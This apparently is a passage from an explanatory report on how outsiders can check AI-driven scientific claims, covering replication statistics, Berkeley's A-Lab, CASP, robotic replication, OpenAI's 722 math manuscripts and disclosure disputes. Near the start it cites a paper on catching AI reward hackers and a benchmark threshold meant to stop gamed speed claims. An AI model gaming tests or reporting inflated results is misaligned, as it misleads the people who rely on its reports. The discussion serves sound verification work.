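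Outsiders can sometimes spot a false claim without running anything. If a kernel has to read 8 gigabytes and the GPU can read 2,000 gigabytes a second, the kernel takes at least 4 milliseconds to run. A reported time of 0.1 milliseconds must be wrong, regardless of the evaluation program's result.

The last requirement is a baseline that both sides accept, preferably the best existing method. Suppose a simple program takes 100 seconds, an expert's version takes 10 and an AI's takes 20. The AI's version is five times as fast as the simple program but half as fast as the expert's. The benchmark in *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* counts code as a success only if it works correctly and reaches at least 95% of the expert's speedup, so the AI's version would not qualify.

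Chip designers now have a public contest that meets several of these conditions. Venkat's *How team Archgen Ranked First in the HRT (Hudson River Trading)* describes the Macro Placement Challenge of 2026, in which every team worked on the same IBM designs with the same time limit and the organizers verified the scores. But the contest ranked layouts by proxy cost. If its proxy is as weakly related to final quality as the one Cheng and colleagues studied, the winning program may not produce the best chips.

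## Independent replication of experimental results

Claims about cells, patients or materials are harder to check than claims about a program's speed, which anyone with the right machine can measure again. If the data came from an unlucky sample or a contaminated dish, rerunning the analysis will give the same wrong answer, so somebody has to repeat the experiment and collect new data.

### What happened when researchers repeated published experiments

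Before AI systems wrote papers, scientists had found that many published results failed to replicate. In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals, using the original materials where it could. Of the original studies, 97% had statistically significant results, which by the usual standard means that data at least as striking would turn up less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect. Only 36% of the replications had significant results, and their effects were about half as large as those in the original studies.

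Cancer studies did not replicate much better. According to The New York Times (2026), Brian Nosek, who worked on the psychology project, later joined cancer biologists to repeat 50 experiments on animals and human cells, and fewer than half of the results held up.

SCORE, a broader US programme, involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). One of its papers, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers in fields from economics to education. The replications found a significant effect in the original direction for 55% of the claims, or 49% if every paper counts equally. For about 10% of the papers, the effect was significant but in the opposite direction.

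The effects also shrank, with the median correlation falling from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes along with the other, so a typical effect accounted for about 6% of the variation in the original studies and 1% in the replications.

The replication success rate depends on how success is defined. The SCORE researchers tried 13 definitions and got rates from 29% to 75%. The highest rate came from pooling the new data with the original data, which counts the original result as part of the evidence for the claim being tested.

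A failed replication doesn't prove that the original claim was false, because no replication is exact. The SCORE researchers give the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. Somebody repeating it today has to choose between Obama and the current president, and the right choice depends on what the original finding was about.

### Why so many positive results fail

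One cause is low power, where power is a study's chance of detecting an effect that is really there. Small studies have low power, so they miss many real effects and exaggerate the ones they find. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 2 points, and a small trial's estimate has a standard error of 2 points. The estimate has to reach about 4 points to be significant. So every trial that gets a significant result in the right direction reports an effect about twice the true size or larger, and a careful replication will look disappointing even though the drug works.

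Another problem is selective reporting. The SCORE researchers estimated that 90% of all the results in 200 papers were statistically significant. Even if every hypothesis in those papers had been true, studies with 80% power would have found significant results only 80% of the time. Either the studies had unusually high power or, more plausibly, researchers left many nonsignificant results out of the papers.

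Researchers can analyse the same data in different ways, for example by leaving out some patients or changing the definition of recovery. Five independent analyses have a 23% chance of producing at least one statistically significant result when there is no real effect, and an AI agent can try hundreds in an afternoon.

Replication sometimes fails only because the original protocol left out details. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, quotes a yeast protocol's instruction to incubate the cells "with shaking overnight". That could mean 12 hours or 24, at 20 revolutions a minute or 400, and the cells may end up in different states. King believes that most biomedical laboratories can repeat their own main findings, and that missing details often explain why other laboratories can't.

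### What share of positive findings are true

The proportion of true findings also depends on how plausible the hypotheses were before anyone tested them. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gives a formula for this. Let $R$ be the prior odds, the number of true hypotheses for each false one among those tested. Let $1-\beta$ be the power, and let $\alpha$ be the false-positive rate, the chance that a test of a false hypothesis comes out positive. Then

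$$\text{share of positive findings that are true} = \frac{(1-\beta)R}{(1-\beta)R + \alpha}.$$

The formula is easier to follow with whole numbers. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses with 80% power and a false-positive rate of 5%.

| Prior odds | True hypotheses | True positives | False positives | Share of positives that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 100 | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 1 to 99 | 10 | 8 | about 50 | 14% |

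The tests are equally good in both rows. The second row looks much worse because it includes so many false hypotheses that a 5% error rate produces more false positives than there are true hypotheses.

Ioannidis adds a term for bias, the proportion of results that should have been negative but that researchers report as positive. With 10% bias, the 64% falls to 39% and the 14% to 5%. He estimates that when a treatment has even odds of working, a positive finding from a large, well-run randomized trial is true about 85% of the time. He also imagines a search through 100,000 gene variants, of which ten affect the risk of schizophrenia. Even with no bias, a variant that just reaches significance has about a 1 in 800 chance of being one of the ten.

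The title of his paper claims more than the formula can prove. In response, Goodman and Greenland (2007) agreed that there are more false claims than many people suspect. But they called the proof partly circular, because the model limits how strong the evidence from any study can be. Ioannidis (2007) replied that the equations work for any significance threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.001, with a study large enough to keep its power at 80%, raises the 14% to 89%.

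The model also treats hypotheses as either true or false, but real effects vary in size. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* notes that critics have found some of Ioannidis's assumptions too pessimistic. The formula is correct given its inputs, but nobody can look up $R$ for a whole field. For existing fields, the replication projects are better evidence than any assumed value of $R$.

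### Ten thousand hypotheses from an AI system

The formula is most useful for new sources of hypotheses, such as AI systems, for which few replications exist. *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Cornelio, Ito et al., 2025) warns that AI systems already produce hypotheses faster than people can check them. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2026) predicts that the cost of producing another hypothesis will approach zero, while the cost of testing it in a laboratory will probably stay high. It cites an estimate of $2.6 billion to bring a new drug to market.

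Suppose an AI system proposes 10,000 hypotheses with prior odds of 1 to 99, so 100 of them are true. Testing them all once, with the same power and error rate as before, gives 80 true positives and 495 false ones. A user who announced all 575 as discoveries would be wrong about six out of seven of them. Testing those 575 again, independently, leaves 64 true and about 25 false, and a third round leaves 51 true and one false. The second and third rounds add less than 7% to the number of experiments, but about half of the true hypotheses fail in one of the three rounds.

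A large number of weak hypotheses is manageable when the first test needs few resources, but it is a serious problem in medicine, where each test may need hundreds of volunteers. Tomašev and colleagues point out that records of past patients can't replace these tests, because they can't establish causes on their own.

How much a positive finding can be trusted depends on whether more than 1 in 100 of the AI system's hypotheses are true. If half were true, 94% of its positive findings from a single test would be true. An outsider can estimate the share that are true by testing a random sample of the system's hypotheses, including those the user didn't publicize.

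There is a little evidence of this kind about Kosmos, an AI system that analyses data and reads the literature to make discoveries. *Kosmos* (2025), by the system's developers, says that the system makes discoveries "validated by domain experts". As part of their evaluation, the developers asked scientists to mark a sample of the system's statements as supported or refuted. *When AI Does Science* (2025) treats the system's outputs as preliminary and tests three of its hypotheses about radiation biology on cell and patient data, partly by comparing a correlation with those expected by chance in simulations. One hypothesis succeeded, one failed and one was ambiguous. Three hypotheses are far too few to estimate $R$, but the result is a good reason not to treat Kosmos's proposals as findings.

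### What a second experiment is worth

Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, rewrites Ioannidis's formula in a way that makes replications easy to add. A positive result multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by

$$\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha} = \frac{0.8}{0.05} = 16.$$

If the odds that a finding is true start at 1 to 99, one positive study raises them to 16 to 99, which is the 14% in the table. An independent positive replication multiplies the odds by 16 again, giving 256 to 99, or 72%. A negative replication is weaker evidence than people tend to assume. It multiplies the odds by $0.2/0.95$, or about 0.21, so a finding with a 64% chance of being true still has a 27% chance after one negative replication.

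Genetics shows why a single positive study isn't enough. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) cites a survey of reported links between gene variants and common diseases. Of the 166 links that researchers had studied at least three times, only six were consistently replicated.

The jump from 14% to 72% depends on the second study's errors being independent of the first's. If both laboratories bought the same contaminated chemical, a false positive in the first will probably recur in the second. This table shows how much a second positive result adds to the 14% if the second study still detects 80% of real effects.

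| How often the second study repeats a false positive | Share of twice-confirmed findings that are true |
|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 72% |
| 10% | 56% |
| 20% | 39% |
| 50% | 21% |
| 80% | 14% |

In the last row, the second study confirms false findings as often as true ones, so it adds no evidence. A study that repeats half of the first one's false positives may look just like a replication, but it raises the figure only from 14% to 21%.

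King makes the same point about laboratory robots. A robot can repeat a systematic error "with exceptional precision", and a shared software defect can make several laboratories reproduce the same mistake. Taking more readings doesn't correct a systematic error. If a balance reads 2% too high, the average of a thousand readings will also be 2% too high. King concludes that independent replication requires different equipment, implementations and locations, and that agreement between instruments that fail in different ways is especially valuable.

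This also applies to AI systems that check each other's work. In Google's audit of AI-written papers, five AI judges inspected a program that had scrambled a table's columns, and four of them missed the problem. If each judge independently missed such problems 20% of the time, at least four of the five would miss the same one less than 1% of the time. One case is weak evidence, and perhaps this problem was hard to spot. But if problems that are hard for one model to spot are also hard for the others, a unanimous vote is much weaker evidence than it seems.

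### The new materials of Berkeley's A-Lab

A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, shows what can happen when the system that makes a prediction and the system that checks it have the same blind spot. In November 2023 its developers announced that it had made 41 new inorganic compounds out of 58 attempted, in 17 days. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, describe how it worked:

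1. The researchers picked target compounds from the Materials Project, a database of calculated crystal structures.
2. AI models trained on published recipes proposed ingredients and a temperature.
3. Robots mixed the powders, heated them and measured how the product scattered X-rays.
4. Other AI models worked out from the X-ray pattern which compounds were in the product.
5. If less than half of the product was the target, the system tried another recipe.

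Each crystal structure produces its own X-ray pattern. To identify a sample, chemists adjust a model of the crystal until its calculated pattern matches the measured one, a procedure called Rietveld refinement. A-Lab also automated this step.

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon said publicly that the paper had "very serious problems" (Chemistry World, 2024). He and Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then led a reanalysis of all the claimed products, including two that the researchers had obtained with human help. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) concludes that none of the 43 materials was new.

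Their main objection concerns disorder. In a mixed crystal of sodium chloride and potassium chloride, the sodium and potassium atoms occupy the same set of positions at random. If they alternated regularly, the crystal would count as a different compound. The Materials Project lists only ordered structures, so an ordered version of a well-known disordered compound can appear there as a new compound. Leeman and colleagues think this happened with about two thirds of the claimed successes. X-rays don't always reveal the difference, because the two versions can have almost the same diffraction pattern.

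A-Lab took its targets from the Materials Project, and the models that analyzed its X-ray patterns were trained partly on the same database. To identify a target, the models compared the measured pattern with one simulated from the database's ordered structure. If the database was wrong about how a compound's atoms were ordered, the check was likely to repeat the error.

Leeman and colleagues also criticize the logic of the check. If a chemist heats three elements together to make a new compound of all three, the product may just be a mixture of known two-element compounds. The chemist has to show both that the new compound can explain the pattern and that known substances can't. In their view, A-Lab had mostly looked for evidence that it had made the new compound.

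In December 2023, Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, posted more data to support the original results. He agreed that a human could do a better refinement but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

The developers later conceded the point about novelty in an *Author Correction*, writing that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They rechecked the patterns by hand and now count 36 successes out of 57 targets, with four more inconclusive. They also dropped the compound that had leaked from the training data.

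The two sides disagree less than it first appears about what was in the powders. The corrected paper counts a synthesis as successful if it produces either an ordered or a partly disordered version of the target. A known disordered compound can therefore count as a success for A-Lab even though, as the critics say, it isn't new. Some disagreement remains because Leeman and colleagues also think that some samples were mixtures of other known compounds.

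Chemistry World's account and the correction both describe people reanalysing A-Lab's own X-ray patterns. The reanalysis was enough to expose the problem with novelty, but was possible only because the patterns were available. It was not a replication, which would require another laboratory to follow the recipes, make the powders and preferably examine them with a different technique. Leeman and colleagues note that several chemical societies already expect researchers who report new materials to measure the composition as well as the structure.

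### Predictions that outsiders can score

When an AI system makes predictions, outsiders can check them without repeating an experiment by comparing them with experimental results that the system's developers haven't seen. CASP, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, has done this every two years since 1994. The organizers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have determined but not published, or will soon determine. They give the contestants only each protein's amino acid sequence. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measured structures.

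At a 2020 contest in predicting protein structures, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 got a median score of 92.4 out of 100. Predictions that score around 90 are roughly as accurate as structures found by laboratory methods. DeepMind couldn't have tuned the system to the answers or left out the proteins on which it did badly, because other people chose the proteins and held the answers. The experimenters had also worked out most of the structures without AlphaFold 2's predictions, so they were unlikely to have made the same errors as the program on those proteins. (In a few cases, they used its predictions to solve a structure they had been stuck on.) The overall result was therefore convincing even to people who had no access to the program.

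A contest like this measures how reliable the system is across many proteins, but any single prediction can still be wrong. The score also applies best to proteins like those in the contest. King notes that the AlphaFold database now has predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, far more than anyone will measure. Some are bound to be of kinds that are hard to study in the laboratory and are therefore rarely included in contests.

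### Testing proteins that an AI designed

A newly designed protein has no existing measurements, so somebody has to make it and test it to check the design. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) reports laboratory tests of proteins that were each designed to bind to one of five targets. UA.News, summarizing a report in *Nature*, says that about 11% of the proteins bound.

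That is a much better rate than 1 in 100, but a design that nobody has tested will still probably fail. A positive test result can also be wrong. Suppose the test detects 80% of the designs that bind and wrongly reports binding for 5% of the rest. An 11% hit rate would mean that about 8% of the designs bind, and only 58% of the apparent hits would be real. If the test wrongly reported binding for just 1% of the rest, the same hit rate would mean that 92% of the hits were real. These error rates are made up, but they show why an outsider should ask how the laboratory checked for false positives, for instance by including proteins known not to bind.

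Another laboratory that has the sequence of a successful design can make the protein and test it by a different method, without access to GPT-6. A positive result would be good evidence that the protein binds. It wouldn't show how much GPT-6 contributed to the design, because specialized biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates.

### A robot that repeats published experiments

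Few scientists spend time replicating other people's work. King points out that replications are hard to fund and publish, and can provoke hostility from the original researchers. He argues that only automation can raise the share of results that anyone checks.

For *Testing the reproducibility and robustness of the cancer biology literature by robot* (2022), Roper, Abdel-Rehim and colleagues used software to search 12,260 papers on breast cancer for statements that a drug changes a gene's activity. The software found about 36,000, and the researchers chose 74 that were medically interesting and practical to test. Two teams then used a laboratory robot called Eve to treat two kinds of breast cancer cell with each drug and measure the gene's activity.

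Roper and colleagues call 43 of the statements "repeatable" and 22 "reproducible" or "robust". The second number is more useful to an outsider, because a statement could count as repeatable if one team found a significant change in one kind of cell, even if the change was the opposite of what the paper had reported, as it was in about a dozen of the 43 cases. For example, one paper had reported that resveratrol, a plant compound, raises the activity of PTEN, a gene that suppresses tumours, but in Eve's experiments resveratrol lowered that activity in both kinds of cell. For the 22, the change went in the reported direction, but only six of these confirmations were in the same kind of cell as the original.

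Some of the 22 may also have succeeded by luck. Each statement had up to four chances to succeed, across two teams and two kinds of cell. If none of the drugs had any effect and each test had a 5% false-positive rate, about 14 of the 74 statements would have shown a significant change in at least one test, about seven of them in the right direction. Twenty-two is clearly more than seven, so Eve did confirm some real effects, but an outsider can't be sure which.

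The 52 statements that Eve didn't confirm may still be true. Roper and colleagues note that cells with the same name can change over the years in different laboratories, and that Eve's procedure differed from the original ones. Many of the papers measured proteins, while Eve measured gene activity, and the two don't always change together.

The experiment was only partly independent. The two teams worked months apart and used slightly different procedures, but they shared a laboratory and a robot, Eve. By King's own standard, a fault in Eve could have skewed both teams' results. Using a second robot of a different make, in another city, would make each confirmation stronger evidence.

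Low cost is the strongest argument for robots. Roper and colleagues estimate that testing the remaining statements would take five years and about $10 million, or $278 each. The cancer biology project spent $52,574 on each paper it completed. This comparison overstates the robot's cost advantage, since a single statement about one drug and one gene is much simpler than the main results of a paper. Still, at $278 each, testing 10,000 AI-made hypotheses this simple would cost about $2.8 million, and repeating the 575 positive results would cost another $160,000.

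## What must be disclosed about how results were found and chosen

Outsiders usually see only the results that an AI system's user chose to publish. Those results can all be correct and still give a false impression of how often the system is right, which only testing all of its hypotheses would show. Suppose two companies each announce that their AI has solved ten open problems, but one company tried 20 problems and the other tried 10,000. The proofs may be equally good, but the first system solved half of the problems it was given and the second solved one in a thousand.

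The denominator is the total number of attempts, including failures. In the exercise that screened 700 Erdős conjectures, five of the AI system's solutions seemed to be new. "Five new theorems" and "a success rate of 0.7%" are both accurate, but only the second helps somebody decide whether to try the system on their own problem. A proof doesn't show how many other attempts failed, so outsiders have to rely on the user to report that number.

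### 372 results from about 4,000 problems

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased AI model. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results in 17 fields, and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the company claimed to have solved 63% of the 372 problems fully and special cases of another 27%. So about 9% of the 4,000 problems led to a published result, and about 6% to a claimed full solution.

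Leech and colleagues call this "insanely impressive", but note that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45%. Both rates could be right if they were measured on different problems. A model that solves half of the easier problems and 5% of the harder ones will solve 45.5% of a set in which nine tenths of the problems are easier, but only 9.5% of a set in which nine tenths are harder. A success rate therefore means little unless the user explains how they chose the problems.

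The release also covers 90 (18%) of the top 500 open problems in an AI-made ranking. That percentage is a success rate only if the model tried all 500.

A success rate also depends on whether the denominator counts problems or attempts. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI says almost all the results came from a single AI agent and a single prompt. But a user can run the same prompt many times. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each run has a 9.6% chance of solving it at least once in ten runs. A reader who knows only the total of 4,000 problems can't tell that model from one that solves 9.6% of them on the first run.

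Failed attempts also add to the cost. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took as much computing as roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. If the failures took as long as the successes, each published result took about 32 hours of computing and cost roughly $1,000 to $11,000.

Even a reader who cares only about whether a proof is correct should want to know how many problems the model tried. Suppose, to use a made-up rate, that the model writes a convincing but wrong proof for 2% of the problems it can't solve, and that OpenAI publishes every convincing proof. If OpenAI published 372 results after trying 400 problems, fewer than one would be wrong on average, but if it had tried 4,000 problems, about 74 would be wrong. This worry doesn't apply to theorems that Lean has checked, but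 many of the papers had no Lean code.

OpenAI withdrew three papers a day after releasing them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, some to repair proofs or correct statements. Leech and colleagues consider repairs like these normal in research mathematics. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he suspected there would be more errors.

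Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%, but that reflects only the problems found in one day, when hardly anyone had read the papers. Errors can also spread from one paper to another. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can tell whether any given equation has a solution in whole numbers, which settled Hilbert's tenth problem. The release includes a proof of the same result for solutions in fractions, but it depends on two other new results from the release, so an error in either could invalidate it.

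### What the Lean percentages count

In the first few days, some reports said Lean had checked 22% of the release and others said 42%. The difference seems to come mostly from what they counted.

The 42% is a share of papers. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarizes a report in The Verge, gives OpenAI's figure of 300 formalized "top-line results" out of 719 manuscripts, the number left after the three withdrawals. Leech and colleagues also give 42%, describing it as the share with a complete Lean proof.

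Actu Alt Plus reports that Lean had verified the main result of 162 of the 722 manuscripts, or 22%. But 162 is 44% of the 372 families, so the article probably divided a count of families by the number of manuscripts. Otherwise, OpenAI would have had to formalize nearly 140 more papers in about a day, which seems unlikely even though it had promised to add more formalizations.

Counting families of papers instead of individual papers can overstate how much has been checked. If every family has three papers and Lean has checked one in each, coverage is 100% of families but 33% of papers. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow's catalogue, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), puts a Lean badge on each family that has a formalization. Its 40 families in theoretical computer science contain 73 papers, so a badge doesn't mean Lean has checked every paper in the family.

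Neither count shows how many papers have a main theorem that Lean has checked. Buzzard found that the code states something else for about 38 of his 290 results, which leaves about 252. If each of these is a separate paper, they make up 35% of the 719. OpenAI did warn readers, in a statement quoted in the catalogue, that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

### What the Advisory Group asked for

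A week before the release, mathematicians had told OpenAI what they wanted. AGMAI, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, has nine members, including the Fields medallists Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. OpenAI had approached some of them about setting up an external advisory board, but they decided, with OpenAI's agreement, to form an independent group instead. The members accept no payment for this work and have no power over any company's decisions.

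On September 29 the group published its recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*. More than 600 people had replied to its survey, which asked about OpenAI's announcement that it had many results, made without giving any details. The group says "a clear plurality" of respondents supported its recommendations. A plurality can be less than half, and people chose whether to reply, so the survey is better evidence of what concerned mathematicians wanted than of what most mathematicians think.

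The group's first request was that AI companies stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models that other researchers can't use. OpenAI didn't agree. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that such testing helps it develop tools for mathematics and other sciences. The company also says it is working to release the model.

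A company needs to test a model before releasing it, but while the model stays closed, outsiders have to trust the company's count of how many problems the model attempted. With access, they could choose 100 problems themselves, run the model on each and count the successes.

The group's other recommendations assume that companies will carry on anyway. If a mathematician fully understands a paper, the usual rules of publication apply. For papers that nobody understands yet, the group lists what the company should provide. The table compares the main items with OpenAI's release.

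| What the group asked for | What OpenAI provided in October |
|---|---|
| The model's name | "An internal frontier model" |
| The prompts for each result | Prompts for ten results, according to Leech and colleagues |
| A summary of the model's reasoning for each result | Summaries for ten results |
| The time taken and estimated cost of each result | Estimates in terms of ChatGPT Pro use, averaging about three hours |
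| How many comparable problems the model failed to solve, and how the company chose the problems | Statistics on attempts, with a total of about 4,000 problems |
| A scholarly repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own GitHub repository, with rules for revisions and citations |
| Formal proofs where possible, and a clear formalization status for every paper | Formal proofs for about 42% of the papers, with more promised |
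| Citations of related ideas, and readable papers | A promise to improve both in future releases |

OpenAI did fairly well at disclosing how many problems its model attempted. Most mathematicians don't give even a rough total of the problems they tried and failed to solve. But the group asked for failures on problems "of comparable difficulty", because failing on 3,600 famous conjectures is very different from failing on 3,600 routine exercises.

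The reasoning summaries are much less complete, covering only ten of the 372 results. Unless OpenAI picked those ten at random, they may not be typical. Leech and colleagues also object to calling the summaries "reasoning traces", because each one only summarizes the model's attempts. An outsider could learn more from ten results chosen at random after the release.

The three-hour average also has at least one important exception. In a 199-page paper, the model proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the primes are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. OpenAI says this result did not come from its standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that it needed far more than three hours of computing. An estimate of the computing time for a similar breakthrough could be badly wrong if it relied on the average.

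Hosting the papers on GitHub is a smaller problem. OpenAI records corrections and withdrawals in a public file, so readers can see what changed. But the company could delete the repository, and a mathematician who cites a paper needs the cited version to stay available. The group therefore wanted an archive outside any AI company's control, with a permanent identifier for each paper and a record of every change. OpenAI says it is looking into alternatives hosted by the mathematical community.

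Earlier proposals asked more of individual researchers. The international *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, as reported by the London Mathematical Society, recommends that researchers disclose their use of AI tools and take responsibility for the correctness of their results. This approach works less well when a company publishes hundreds of papers that nobody there fully understands, so it makes sense that AGMAI addressed its list to the companies.

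### The dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof

Records of how somebody found a proof also matter when two groups claim credit for the same idea. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on the Navier–Stokes equations for about a year, with some help from AI agents, when OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its own agents had solved the Millennium Prize problem about these equations. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his and Alpöge's unpublished work, according to Live Science's *“Why would you ruin your career?”* (2026).

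OpenAI denies having seen that work. In a write-up quoted in *A Modest Proposal* (Woit, 2026), OpenAI says it began the effort on September 1, after hearing a rumour that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. The company later realized that the rumour was related to Alpöge. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool, but according to Live Science, OpenAI says that Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the model.

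The source of the rumour is also unclear. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had been curious about "rumors on the internet". Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, found no such rumour online from as early as September 1. The one he knew of first appeared on September 4. He had also heard a rumour that Alpöge told colleagues at Anthropic about the work and that the news reached OpenAI, possibly with some information about the method.

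The two sides agree that news of somebody else's work prompted OpenAI's effort. They disagree about whether OpenAI also got the method. There are three ways in which Buckmaster and Alpöge's work could have helped:

- **OpenAI knew that the problem might be solvable.** This doesn't supply any step of the proof, but it is a good reason to spend money on one problem rather than another. Woit cites an estimate that OpenAI used more than $10 million of computing. OpenAI says it committed the resources because it was making progress on an easier problem.
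- **Employees knew something about the method and put it in the prompts.** A dated log of everything people typed would help to settle this. A commenter on Woit's post says Buckmaster was told that the model got only the problem statement, but a report of what somebody was told is not a log.
- **The model had learned from Buckmaster's prompts.** The log of OpenAI's own prompts wouldn't reveal this. An investigator would need to know what data OpenAI had trained the model on, and when.

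Even if only the first is true, the proof is weaker evidence of what the model can do on other problems. A company is more likely to succeed on a problem it picked because somebody seems to have solved it than on a famous problem it picked at random.

Nobody outside OpenAI has the records needed to rule out the other two. As with Erdős problem 728, the Lean proof can't show where the method came from. OpenAI's denial may well be true, but it comes from one side of the dispute. Similar disputes happened before AI. Peter Shor, commenting on Woit's post, recalls somebody who described a problem and a general approach to a researcher at another university. Soon afterwards, that researcher posted a paper with a similar result, and there was little the first person could do about it.

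Woit proposed that mathematicians who use AI agents should follow the standards of experimental science and explain in detail how they got their results. Another commenter objected that nobody asks this of people, who might truthfully say the idea came to them while putting the bins out. Woit replied that the aim was to help mathematicians understand the new tools, not to make discoveries repeatable.

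The objection is right about the theorem, but OpenAI also announced that 10,000 agents had solved the problem in 88 hours. That is a claim about an experiment, and readers can't assess it without knowing what the agents started with.

### Which objections apply to a checked theorem

Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, makes a more general objection. The paper, previously titled *The Refutability Gap*, argues that the claim that language models reason their way to new science fails the philosopher Karl Popper's test, which is that a scientific claim must be open to refutation. A model's proof may be original, or it may reproduce somebody's work without credit, and outsiders don't have the records to tell which. Mossel describes four pitfalls:

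1. Outsiders can't search a commercial model's training data, so they can't tell whether it already contained the discovery, perhaps in different words or another language.
2. Companies keep updating their models, so even the original team may be unable to repeat the experiment.
3. Users generally don't publish their full conversations with the model, so readers can't tell how much of the discovery came from the user.
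4. Users often leave out failed attempts, and they don't show what the same people could have achieved without AI.

None of these gives a reason to doubt that a checked theorem is true. The second matters only to someone measuring the model's ability, and keeping a copy of the old version would solve it. The third affects who deserves credit.

The fourth affects claims that AI made a difference. Mossel's example is AlphaTensor, a DeepMind system that in 2022 found new ways to multiply matrices. Other researchers later showed that standard search methods could find some of the same schemes. This weakened the case that finding them had required AI, though the schemes were still correct.

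The first pitfall is more complicated because "new" can mean two things. A theorem is new to mathematics if nobody has published it, which outsiders can investigate by searching the literature. It is new to the model if the model did not see it during training, and usually only the company has the data needed to check that. If the model had learned from an unpublished proof in somebody's prompts, for example, its theorem would be new to mathematics but not to the model.

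*AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, from the Institute of Mathematics and its Applications, asks how anyone can tell a new AI proof from a clever reformulation of existing work. Mossel describes how users can get this wrong without meaning to. A user asks the model whether a result is known, the model replies that its search didn't find the result, and the user then declares it new.

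This worry is more serious for obscure problems than for famous ones. If someone had already published a proof that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, some number theorist would almost certainly have noticed. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who wrote that nobody had imagined proving such a strong result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. So the model almost certainly didn't copy the whole proof, but it could have borrowed ideas, since the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

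AGMAI recommends that companies search the literature and cite the papers that first introduced the ideas in a proof, even if the model found those ideas independently. The earlier mathematicians then get credit whether or not anyone can tell what the model had seen. The recommendation doesn't help with unpublished work like Buckmaster's, which a literature search can't find.

Mossel's own remedy is much more demanding. It requires the training code, the training data, the model and the full log of prompts and responses to be public before a discovery attributed to an AI system counts as scientifically valid. IBM's Granite models meet the first three conditions, but none of the major commercial language models makes its training data available. Requiring all this is far too strict for accepting a theorem, since Lean can check a proof without any of it. It is more reasonable for accepting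 a claim that the model reasoned its way to the proof without help.

Even publishing everything wouldn't fully settle the question, because a search of the training data could miss an idea expressed in an unfamiliar way. Outsiders can also test claims about reasoning without the data. Mossel suggests comparing how well a model answers questions about older knowledge and about newly derived knowledge. If it did well on old problems but failed on equally hard ones that nobody had posed or solved before its training ended, that would be evidence that it mostly retrieves other people's work. Outsiders need access to the model to run this test, and as of October 2026 OpenAI had not released the one that wrote the 722 manuscripts.

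## Results whose method is kept secret

OpenAI published the proofs in its 722 manuscripts but kept the model behind them private. Sometimes a company keeps the result private too. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

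The companies added that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers.

### What outsiders knew that day

US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but outsiders had only official statements, with nothing to check. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", yet the National Security Agency urged the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum systems.

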